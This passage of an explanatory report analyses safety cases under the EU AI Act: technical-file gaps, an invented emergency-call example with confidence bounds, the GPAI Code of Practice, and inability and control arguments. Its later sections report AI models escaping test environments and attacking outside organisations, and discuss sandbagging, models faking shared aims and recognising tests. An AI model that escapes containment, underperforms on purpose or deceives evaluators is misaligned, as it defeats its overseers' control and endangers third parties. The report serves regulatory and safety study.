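| Transparency | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Accountability | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Quality management | 4 | 4 | 0 |
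| Risk management | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Technical documentation | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Record-keeping | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Even 13 is slightly too high, because for some of the tests the assessor only has to find out whether somebody else ran one. For example, the assessor checks whether the company tests for adversarial attacks.

The resulting mapping has the outline of a safety case, with requirements at the top and checks at the bottom, but it has no arguments in between. An assessor can confirm that an operator is able to take control of the system at any time, but this does not show that the operator would notice the need to. The mapping does not explain why its seven checks on oversight would be enough to show that. Buscemi and colleagues introduce the section on risk management by saying that residual risks must be acceptable, but none of the nine checks that follow covers whether they are. Two of the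 nine are mainly about whether the system counts as high-risk.

The mapping is still useful for making assessments more consistent. Two assessors in different countries who work through the same 66 checks will at least look at the same things, which partly addresses the ExamAI participants' worry about auditors who disagree. Buscemi and colleagues present the mapping as a common reference that others can extend, and do not claim that it is exhaustive.

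They tried the mapping on software from the Swedish truck maker Scania that looks for cyberattacks inside a vehicle's network. Engineers had tested the software with synthetic attacks, and a person had to verify its less confident detections. The documentation was to record known limits of the data, such as thin coverage of rare timing attacks. In a safety case, that thin coverage would be a defeater the author had to address, since an attacker who knew of the gap would choose a timing attack. The mapping includes it only as a detail in the description of a dataset. The Scania results also have no entry for risk evaluation, though the project was still under way.

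*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (September 2026) could help support another weak claim, that a company has thought of every hazard. It lists the sources of risk that Articles 9 to 15 imply without naming, and a company could compare its own hazards with that list. The comparison would be decent evidence that the company had overlooked no hazard the Act covers, but weaker evidence that it had overlooked none at all.

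### Arguing about rights

Article 9 covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so an argument over the Act's requirements needs claims about both. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to do this that was proposed to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. A project team first makes a rough analysis of the risks, then consults the people the system may affect and assesses with them how severely it could harm their rights.

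The team writes an assurance case only after that. It chooses goals such as fairness or accountability, works out what properties the system and the project need to reach them, acts to establish those properties and collects evidence of what it did. An author could easily go wrong at the last step, because evidence that a team rebalanced its data is not by itself evidence that the outcomes are fair.

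Leslie and colleagues want the people affected to read the result, whereas the AI Act's file goes to the authorities. The people affected may notice harms that neither the company nor an official would think of. But the framework runs to more than 300 pages, and the template for the first risk analysis takes up about 130 of them, so a small firm would need something much shorter.

*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) offers a reusable GSN pattern for such arguments. It quotes a description of assurance cases as giving "defeasible reasons for believing that a claim is true". That description suits claims about rights, because a claim that a system treats everyone fairly often stands until someone identifies a group the author overlooked.

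In a safety case, the author can often add up the harm and compare the total with a limit, but a total is not enough for an argument about rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds that include language, and a system could make few errors overall while making most of them on calls from people who speak with an accent. The author therefore needs a separate claim for each group at risk. Companies may need help with this. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed developers, sellers and users of AI, and its report *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025) describes practical guidance on applying the Act as much needed.

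### An invented example: ranking emergency calls

In this invented example, a company sells software that listens to emergency calls and ranks them by urgency, so that dispatchers send ambulances to the worst cases first. This is a high-risk use under Annex III, and the company carries out the conformity assessment itself. One customer is in a region with 2,000 life-threatening calls a year. Ranking one of these calls below the top category counts as a miss. Before testing, the company sets a limit of 1%, or 20 misses a year.

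It then runs the software on recordings of 1,500 past life-threatening calls. The software misses 9 of them, or 0.6%, which would come to 12 a year. The company fills in its risk register:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Software ranks a life-threatening call too low |
| Limit set before the test | 1% of life-threatening calls |
| Test result | 9 missed out of 1,500 (0.6%) |
| Residual risk | Acceptable |

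Everything in the row is accurate, and most managers would sign it. But the company wants to know about next year's calls, and 1,500 recordings are only a sample. If the software's true miss rate is *p*, the probability of 9 or fewer misses in the test is

P(*X* ≤ 9) = Σ<sub>k = 0…9</sub> C(1500, *k*) *p*<sup>k</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>1500 − k</sup>

The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%, here about 1.04%. Software that missed 1.04% of calls would still do this well in one test out of 20. Since 1.04% is above the limit, the test does not establish at 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than 1% of calls, and the expected number of misses a year could be 21 rather than 12.

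The company only just fell short. With 8 misses instead of 9, the bound would have been about 0.96%, and the actual result would have been good enough at 93% confidence. This evidence doesn't justify calling the software dangerous, and 0.6% is still the best single estimate. The row is a problem because "0.6%, acceptable" could stand for much weaker evidence. One miss in 150 calls is also under 1%, but the upper bound would then be about 3.1%, or 62 misses a year.

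The software passed if the threshold the company wrote down beforehand was a measured rate below 1%, but failed if the company required 95% confidence that the true rate was below 1%, which fits the word "probabilistic" in Article 9(8) better.

Drafting the argument before the test would have helped, because the author would have had to justify using 1,500 calls, which was too few. If the true miss rate is 0.6%, a test of 1,500 calls has only about a 46% chance of producing the 8 or fewer misses needed. The company would have needed about 3,300 calls for an 80% chance of success.

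### Callers who speak a second language

Of the 1,500 recordings, 120 come from people speaking the local language as a second language. The software missed none of these, so the company can truthfully report a miss rate of 0% for this group, which looks better than the rate for everyone else.

With no misses in 120 calls, the upper bound is the miss rate *p* at which such a run has a 5% probability, so (1 − *p*)<sup>120</sup> = 0.05, and *p* is about 2.5%. If second-language speakers also make 8% of next year's life-threatening calls, that is 160 calls and as many as 4 misses at the upper bound, when a 1% limit would allow 1 or 2. The test is therefore only weak evidence that the software meets the limit for these callers, though it gives no reason to think that the software treats them worse.

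To support a claim that the miss rate is less than 1%, the company would need 299 recordings from this group with no misses. Finding them by random collection would mean going through more than 3,700 life-threatening calls, so the company would do better to seek out second-language callers. Alternatively, it could make the weaker claim of 2.5% and explain why it thinks the software is still ready for use.

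### Do dispatchers catch half the misses?

As a second line of defence, dispatchers also hear the calls and can move one up if the software has ranked it too low. To test this, the company takes 200 life-threatening calls at random and gives each a low rank. Dispatchers move 100 of them up. The company concludes that dispatchers catch half of all misses, so the 12 expected each year fall to 6. Even if the software made the 20 misses that the limit allows, only 10 callers would wait longer for help.

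The reasoning has a hidden assumption. The probability that a call gets past both the software and the dispatcher is

P(both miss) = P(software misses) × P(dispatcher misses, given that the software missed)

The trial measured how often dispatchers miss life-threatening calls picked at random, but the company needs to know how often they miss the calls that the software misses. The two rates are equal only if people and software do not tend to fail on the same calls. They may well fail on the same ones, because a caller who whispers, or who describes a heart attack as indigestion, is hard for either to understand.

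Suppose 200 of the 2,000 calls are hard in this way, and that they account for most of the software's misses:

| | Hard calls | Other calls | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening calls a year | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Calls that the software misses | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Share that dispatchers would move up | 10% | 54% | 50% |
| Misses that dispatchers catch | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Callers who wait longer | 9 | 1 | 10 |

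The dispatchers still move up half of a random sample, as in the trial. But they catch only 2 of the 12 real misses, so 10 callers wait longer instead of 6. If the software's true miss rate were also at the upper bound of 1.04%, about 17 callers would wait longer.

Dispatchers could also catch more than the assumed half, because people may be good at hearing panic in a voice when the words sound harmless. The company could start testing this by playing dispatchers the nine calls the software missed. But if they caught five, the company could say with 95% confidence only that dispatchers catch at least a quarter of such calls, so it would need to collect more missed calls, perhaps from other regions.

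The trial may also overstate how many errors dispatchers would catch in daily use. All 200 ranks in the trial were wrong, which gave the dispatchers good reason to become suspicious. In daily use they would see hardly any wrong ranks on life-threatening calls, and might stop checking. Article 14, on human oversight, calls this tendency to rely too much on a system's output "automation bias". It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias, but they could be aware of it and still catch fewer than half the misses.

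### What the file fills in

Here is the company's case as a tree of claims, arguments and evidence (CAE). The notes in brackets compare each node with the minimum contents listed in Annex IV, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

- Claim 1: In this region, at most 10 of the 2,000 life-threatening callers a year wait longer for help because of the software. (Empty. Point 1 covers the purpose and version, but no point calls for a limit on total harm.)
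  - Argument 1: The software misses at most 20 calls, dispatchers catch at least half of those, and the company would notice if this changed. (Empty.)
    - Claim 1.1: The software misses fewer than 1% of life-threatening calls. (Partly filled. Point 2(g) covers the metrics and point 3 the expected accuracy.)
      - Argument 1.1: The recordings resemble next year's calls, and there are enough of them to put the upper bound below 1%. (Mostly empty. Point 2(g) covers the main characteristics of the test data.)
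        - Evidence 1.1: The software missed 9 of 1,500 recorded calls. (Filled by the signed test reports under point 2(g).)
    - Claim 1.2: Dispatchers catch at least half of the calls that the software misses. (Partly filled. Points 2(e) and 3 cover the oversight measures needed, but not how often they have to succeed.)
      - Argument 1.2: Dispatchers do as well on these calls as on others. (Empty.)
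        - Evidence 1.2: Dispatchers moved up 100 of 200 calls in a trial. (Filled, if the company treats the trial as a test under point 2(g).)
    - Claim 1.3: The company would notice within a month if misses doubled. (Empty.)
      - Argument 1.3: Hospitals would report the misses, and a month's reports would be enough to show the change. (Empty.)
        - Evidence 1.3: The monitoring plan. (Filled by point 9.)
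- Claim 2: The software misses fewer than 1% of life-threatening calls from second-language speakers. (Partly filled. Point 3 covers accuracy for particular groups.)
  - Argument 2: A test on 120 of their calls is enough to show this. (Empty, and wrong.)
    - Evidence 2: The software missed none of the 120. (Filled by points 2(g) and 3.)

Annex IV fills the evidence nodes but almost none of the arguments. Some of these gaps do little harm, because an official who knows some statistics could work out the bounds of 1.04% and 2.5% from the test reports in a few minutes. Argument 1.3 is nearly as easy to check. At 12 misses a year, the company expects one a month, and chance alone produces two or more in about a quarter of months. The company would therefore learn very little from a single month with two misses, so Claim 1.3 is false.

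For Argument 1.2, however, an official could suspect that dispatchers struggle with the same calls as the software, but the company never investigated this, so the official could not settle it from the file. Nothing in the file indicates why 10 delayed responses a year would be tolerable, either. A careful reader can therefore recover the argument's statistics and guess at its structure, but cannot recover the missing reasons, because the company never had them.

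Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this recovery with real documents, though for a different law, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, an AI agent searched the files of a small company that makes a wildfire-monitoring system and built 70 CAE trees for seven of that law's requirements. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in the trees, 307 pointed to something in the company's documentation and the other 49 pointed to nothing.

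The 49 are a useful list of gaps for the company to fill. But the 307 show only that the agent could cite a source, and Ikhwantri and colleagues say they did not measure whether the evidence was correct. They also trained a model to judge whether each item of evidence supports the claim above it. The model was right 88% of the time on a test of at most 30 pairs from an outside auditor's records.

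The agent also wrote the arguments itself. This shows that software can construct a plausible argument from a company's files, but not what the company's engineers thought, or whether they considered the argument at all. Given the files on the emergency software, such an agent might well cite the trial as evidence that dispatchers catch half the misses.

### What a good file could have included anyway

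The Act does not prevent the company from filling the empty nodes, since Annex IV sets only a minimum. The missing reasons would fit naturally under several of the annex's points.

Under point 2(b), which calls for the assumptions behind key design choices, the company could state that it assumes dispatchers will catch half the misses, and that this assumption holds only if they do as well on the calls that are hard for the software. Under point 2(e), which calls for an assessment of the oversight needed, it could report what happened when it played dispatchers the nine missed calls. It could put an upper bound next to every result in the test reports, including the one for second-language callers.

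In point 4, the company can explain why it counts misses among life-threatening calls instead of reporting overall accuracy. If the region gets 100,000 calls a year, software that ranked every one of them as not urgent would still be right 98% of the time. Point 5, on risk management, could explain why the company accepts 10 delayed responses a year, probably best by comparing that number with how many life-threatening calls dispatchers ranked too low each year before they had the software. A drop from 40 to 10 would be a large improvement, but if nobody knows the earlier number, the company should say so.

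All this might take three or four pages, and most of the work would go into finding the answers. A company that did it properly would have something close to a short safety case inside an ordinary technical file. It would also take a risk that a less candid competitor avoids. If it writes that the upper bound is 1.04% and the limit is 1%, it gives the authority a reason to object, while a competitor with the same result can write "0.6%, acceptable" and may never be questioned about it.

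## What the code of practice asks of the most capable models

Many companies that build the most capable general-purpose models have signed a code of practice that commits them to explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider a new model's risks acceptable. The maker of the emergency-call software, by contrast, can leave its reasons out of the file, and quite possibly nobody will ask for them. None of the code's ten commitments uses the term "safety case", but they come closer to requiring one than Annex IV does.

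### Article 55 and the code

Article 55 contains the main duties for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, such as testing their models and keeping them secure. Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale harms to people or society in the EU caused by the most advanced capabilities. The article does not require the residual risk to be acceptable or the provider to explain why it released the model. On its own, it requires less argument than Article 9, which requires the hiring company to at least judge its residual risk acceptable.

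No harmonised standard exists for these models yet, so for now a provider can either rely on a code of practice or persuade the Commission that its own means of compliance are adequate. The European Commission's official web page for the code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes it as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with models in the systemic-risk class. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called that chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects these companies to test and secure their models.

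The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the code is adequate for demonstrating compliance. But Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state at the start of the chapter, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission could therefore find a company in breach of the Act even if the company had kept every commitment. Breaking a commitment is not in itself an offence. Article 101 provides for fines for breaching the Act, though the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount.

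The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the list. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55, but it could in principle do so without arguing that its risks are acceptable.

In practice the difference may be smaller. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, infers from the questions the AI Office has sent out that it expects companies either to sign the code or to comply with its chapters in another way (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). If he is right, a company that hasn't signed may face much the same demand for reasons as a signatory.

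### Setting a limit and defending it

A signatory writes two main documents. Its Safety and Security Framework covers the whole company and sets the rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Its Model Report applies those rules to one model. Every signatory has to consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model.

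Under Measure 4.1, the company defines tiers for each of these four risks, based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Arguing that a model stays below a tier is a form of inability argument. The company then describes how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must also justify why using them this way keeps the risk acceptable, a step with no express equivalent in Annex IV.

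A hypothetical developer worries that its model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. It tests the model on a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems and sets its risk threshold at solving half of them. The model solves 38%. Under Measure 4.1, the developer has to explain why the risk is acceptable when a model solves fewer than half. The threshold is arbitrary without supporting evidence, so the developer might cite a trial in which beginners who used a model that scored below 50% got no further than beginners who used a search engine.

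The company must also leave a safety margin that allows for tests failing to bring out everything the model can do. Suppose it allows 10 percentage points. The model's score of 38% becomes 48%, still below the line. But if outside testers had raised the previous model's score by 15 points through better prompting, the same improvement would take the new model to 53%, and a 10-point margin would be hard to defend.

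Samwald and colleagues give less help with the overall risk. They let a company express its estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", but four "moderate" ratings have no obvious sum. A developer with numerical estimates could at least add them up and then defend or reject the total.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, use or sell a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it has to hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The rule recreates the problem that Ryan Greenblatt sees in safety cases, because a company that wants to release a risky model has a reason to lower its risk estimate. The company could also loosen its criteria for acceptable risk, but it must explain every update to the Framework in a changelog, and the AI Office gets the full text.

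### What goes into the Model Report

This table compares the code with Annex IV, using the parts of a claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) tree. The numbers in brackets refer to the code's measures or the annex's points:

| Part of the argument | The code | Annex IV |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The model's systemic risks are acceptable (7.2) | The system complies with the Act (8) |
| Why the limits are the right ones | A justification of the tiers or other criteria (4.1) | Nothing express |
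| Assumptions | Assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model (7.3) | Assumptions behind key design choices (2(b)) |
| Test evidence | All relevant results, the test methods and random samples (7.3) | Test logs and signed reports (2(g)) |
| Evidence from outsiders | Available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers (7.4) | Nothing express |
| What would defeat the argument | Foreseeable conditions under which the justification fails (7.2) | Known limits and foreseeable unintended outcomes (3) |
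| Upkeep | An update when something undermines the justification (7.6) | Relevant changes (6) and a monitoring plan (9) |

The top row matters most. Buhl and colleagues require a safety case to reach a conclusion about an outcome, and "the risks are acceptable" is such a conclusion. Measure 7.2 calls for a "detailed justification" of it, including the safety margins. A well-written Model Report would therefore qualify as a safety case under Buhl and colleagues' requirement.

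Measure 7.2 also requires the developer to state the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The invented developer's model scores 12 points below the line, so the developer could write that its argument fails if anyone finds a way to raise the score by 12 points. Its staff and the AI Office would then have something specific to watch for. The maker of the emergency-call software could likewise have written that its argument fails if dispatchers catch fewer than half the misses, but Annex IV does not clearly require such a statement.

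Under Measure 7.3, which covers evidence, a company has to describe how it ran and scored its tests and how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities. It must also compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place to its risk when the model is at its most capable. This comparison is close to the before-and-after reporting that Bowen and colleagues want from AI companies.

The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that others can interpret the results for themselves. Five are enough to expose a badly broken test. If the model deliberately gave wrong answers half the time, and a reader could recognise this, the reader would have a 1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 97%, chance of seeing it at least once. If it did so one time in ten, the chance would be only about 41%, and the reader would need 29 samples to reach 95%. The AI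 Office can ask for more samples, but it would first need a reason to suspect a problem. Annex IV requires test logs, which may well provide more raw material than this, depending on what an official counts as a log.

A company can also argue that a new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already shown to be safe. It has to justify the comparison in the report, but it can then skip some of the work, such as giving outsiders access for monitoring after release.

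Under Measure 7.4, the company includes any reports from its outside evaluators and security reviewers, within the limits of confidentiality. If no outside evaluator took part, the company has to justify that it met one of the code's conditions for going without one. If the testers who got 15 more points out of the invented developer's last model also evaluated the new one and wrote a report, the developer would normally include it, even if it might have preferred not to mention the earlier result.

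Finally, Measure 7.6 requires the company to update the report once it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. Examples include new tools for the model, better test methods, and a serious incident or near miss, even one involving a similar model. For its most capable models, the company must normally send an update at least every six months. This addresses the complaint about one-off safety cases better than most of the AI literature does. If the company deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the update before releasing the change.

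### What is still missing

A Model Report needs no particular structure. A reader of the invented developer's report would find the score of 38% among the test results, the safety margin in the justification, and the reason for the 50% line in the Framework, which is a separate document. The developer does not have to connect them. In a CAE tree, each link would have its own box, so a reader would easily notice an empty one. But the code's flexibility lets companies try different forms, which may be sensible while nobody knows which works best for AI.

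The code also has no general requirement to record counter-arguments, although the report must include the limitations of the safeguards and uncertainties about how people will use the model. Suppose a biologist at the company objected that the laboratory problems were nothing like real laboratory work, and her managers disagreed. No measure clearly requires the report to mention her objection. In a safety case, it would be a defeater that the author had to answer.

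Measure 8.1 provides for some internal challenge. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of this part of the code, lists the four responsibilities a company must allocate: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The person responsible for assurance tells the board or another independent body whether the company's risk processes and measures are adequate, but might only confirm that staff followed the test procedure without asking whether the test was good. OpenAI's dissent reports go further because the people writing them have to argue against the safety argument itself.

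Nobody has to approve the Model Report before release. A company must confirm its Framework at least two weeks before release and send it to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it, so the office may receive it only about a week before release. The Model Report is due by the day of release. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The interim version has to contain the justification but not the test results, so officials could lack most of the evidence for that justification for up to three weeks after release.

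The public sees less than the AI Office does. Under Measure 10.2, companies publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. Outsiders can therefore study a company's general rules more easily than its argument for a particular model, unless the company chooses to publish more, as Anthropic did with its risk report.

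### How good the companies' frameworks are

The researchers who examined the general rules most closely were not impressed. In December 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from established practice in other safety-critical industries. The criteria fall into four groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, treats them, and governs the whole process.

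The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice on each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%, which is 17 points above the top score but still only about half of the standard. Nearly all the companies failed to quantify how much risk they would tolerate or to name the capabilities at which they would pause development.

A low score doesn't mean that a company is breaking the code, because SaferAI chose the criteria and the code lets companies describe risk in words. Companies may also have improved their frameworks since then. But the justification in Measure 4.1 depends on the missing figure for tolerable risk. A developer that has never decided how much risk is too much can show that its model is below a tier, but it will struggle to explain why the tier is in the right place.

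### The AI Office since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could ask companies about all this but could not punish them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents under Article 91, evaluate models under Article 92, order corrective measures under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also restrict a model's access to the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models already on sale when the duties began in August 2025 have until 2027 to comply (SCL, 2025, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*).

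*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's model evaluation unit had 36 people at the start of enforcement. Checking the arguments properly would keep a team of this size busy even if each company sent only a handful of long reports a year.

On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for companies whose models pose systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described the questions to Euractiv two days later. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for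 failing to answer.

Two incidents over the summer gave the AI Office something more specific to investigate. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), relying on a Euronews report, says the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

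The follow-up questions resemble those a reader of a safety case would ask after someone had refuted one of its claims. The European Commission's notice *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (25 November 2026) says that independent experts contributed questions for the two companies. The office asked about every instance of a model breaching containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. It also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

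The AI Office will find it hard to check the answers. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups, joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They call for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about test results and computing power. The AI Office has at least started on this by holding a workshop on what should qualify an outside evaluator as competent and independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on the workshop.

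The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that it might do so in December or January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Any case would probably depend on whether the Act covers what happened. The Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover them. But Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act.

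The code is less ambiguous here. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, which commits them under Measure 4.2 to continue developing a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. The AI Office could ask each company for its reasoning before the escape, including its assumptions about containment. But if the lawyers are right about the exemption, the Office could not fine either company for an inadequate answer.

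## Arguing that a model cannot cause harm or is contained

If the AI Office asks OpenAI why it considered its models' risks acceptable before the models broke out of a test environment, OpenAI could answer that it thought the models were too weak to do serious damage, or that it expected the environment to contain them. Both answers are claims about what a model could not do, which are harder to support than most claims in a technical file. The hiring company can measure its shortlisting gap on 10,000 applications. But a developer that says its model could not help anyone shut down a power station has to show that the model lacks an ability, and it can't test this by letting people try to shut one down.

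### Four kinds of argument

To explain a developer's options, Clymer and colleagues imagine a robber and a diamond, and ask why the robber won't steal it. Each possible reason has a counterpart for an AI model:

| Argument | Why the diamond is safe | What the developer claims |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | The model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without restrictions |
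| Control | The robber is in jail | The model might cause the harm if it were free to, but safeguards would stop it |
| Trustworthiness | The robber does not steal | The model could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended |
| Deference | The head of a security firm vouches for the diamond | An AI adviser at least as credible as human experts judges the model safe |

A developer can combine these arguments. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to start with the inability argument and move down the table as models become more powerful.

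A trustworthiness argument has to cover situations that nobody tested. If a model behaves well in all of 10,000 test conversations, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate still allows about 300 bad conversations a day on a service that handles a million a day. Users as a group may also try harder than the testers did to make the model misbehave. And a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims might behave well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave.

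Deference is still mostly a plan for the future. In one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company's model, Claude, reviews the assessment of the risk from Claude models. This is a small step towards deference, but Anthropic still makes the assessment itself. A company that relied on such a review would first need a good trustworthiness argument for the reviewer, and it could hardly base that argument on the reviewer's own opinion.

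### An inability argument about cyberattacks

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out an inability argument as a claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) tree. Its main claim is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if released. They put no figure on "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test results to a numerical limit.

Goemans and colleagues then separate conventional attacks from entirely new kinds. Every attack falls into one of these groups by definition, but a developer cannot list the new kinds in advance. For these, they rely on plans to watch for new attacks, revise the safety case and take the model offline in an emergency. Such plans support the claim that the developer would notice and react, not that the model is incapable. Feakins and colleagues criticised this part of the tree for having no argument.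 Goemans and colleagues themselves note that the harm might come faster than the reaction, and that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw its product.

For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, and performs as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer has to test at least the easiest scenarios, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This reasoning suits people better than AI models, which can fail at tasks beginners find easy and still succeed at tasks experts find hard.

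Nobody can safely run such a scenario on a real power grid, so the developer uses proxy tasks, which are safe to test and should predict success at the dangerous activity. Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player uses security skills to find a hidden piece of text in a practice system. The developer also needs to know how well people do without the model. Suppose non-experts with a search engine solve 10% of the challenges, and apprentices solve 40%. Non-experts who use the model solve 22%. With these invented results, the developer can argue as follows:

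1. If the model could raise non-experts to apprentice level, those who used it would solve at least 40% of the challenges.
2. They solved 22%.
3. So the model cannot raise non-experts to apprentice level.

The logic is valid, and the 22% is a measurement, so most of the doubt concerns line 1. One can put rough numbers on it:

P(able | low score) = P(low score | able) × P(able) / [P(low score | able) × P(able) + P(low score | unable) × P(unable)]

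Suppose the developer thought before testing that there was a 30% chance the model had the ability. A model without the ability would get a low score 95% of the time, and a model with it would get one 10% of the time. After a low score, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 4%. With a poorer test, on which a capable model would get a low score half the time, it falls only to about 18%. The developer would report the same score of 22% in both cases.

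The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds. In this example, non-experts more than doubled their score with the model's help, but under the argument, this improvement counts as harmless because they stayed below apprentice level. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that further work should cover attacks that become larger or more frequent, as well as more skilled.

### What can break each step

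| Step | What has to be true | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scenarios | The developer has tested the scenarios that matter | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| Proxy tasks | A dangerous model would do well on them | The developer chooses tasks the model is bad at, or the tasks leave out skills that matter in combination |
| Threshold | The line separates harmless help from dangerous help | Volunteers in a study are less determined than criminals |
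| Result | The score reflects the model's full ability | Weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance |
| Release | The result stays true while people use the model | Better tools or further training |

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, and testers may do it badly. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt. A tester who gives it one attempt will probably record a failure, but with 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%.

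Testers can reduce this problem by training the model on worked solutions and testing it again. Clymer and colleagues warn that this can also fail, for example if there are too few solutions or the model would have succeeded by a different approach. Goemans and colleagues add that a hostile state might have better training examples than the developer.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought current models were very unlikely to be capable of it. Anthropic now takes the possibility more seriously. It lists among the limitations of its August report that its models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes.

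Goemans and colleagues make two important assumptions without evidence: that they have identified every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks, and that they have identified every key way elicitation can fall short. These assumptions are acceptable in a template meant to start a discussion, but a company using the template for a real release would need to defend both.

A sound test result can become outdated after release if someone connects the model to better software or trains it further. The developer can require a wide margin between the score and the threshold, or monitor new tools and repeat the tests. But monitoring is much less useful once anyone can download the model, because the developer can no longer withdraw it.

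### Rising capability uses the argument up

Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as potentially strong but poor at scaling to more powerful AI. They think a model that could automate half of all mental work, by economic value, would probably have some dangerous abilities. In March 2024, they wrote that AI systems seemed "utterly incapable" of causing unacceptable outcomes, such as escaping to an unmonitored server, in any plausible environment. By July 2026, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face.

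The argument starts to weaken before a model passes any dangerous-capability test. Suppose the next model is so good at ordinary programming that, before testing, the developer thinks there is an 80% chance it has the dangerous ability. If it scores low on the original, better test, the chance is still about 30%, compared with 4% for its predecessor. So a developer needs better tests for each stronger model to stay equally sure that it lacks the ability.

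*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research and development have saturated: models now do too well on them for the scores to be informative. Anthropic still rated this risk "low", but with less confidence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list of complaints about the company, including that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks.

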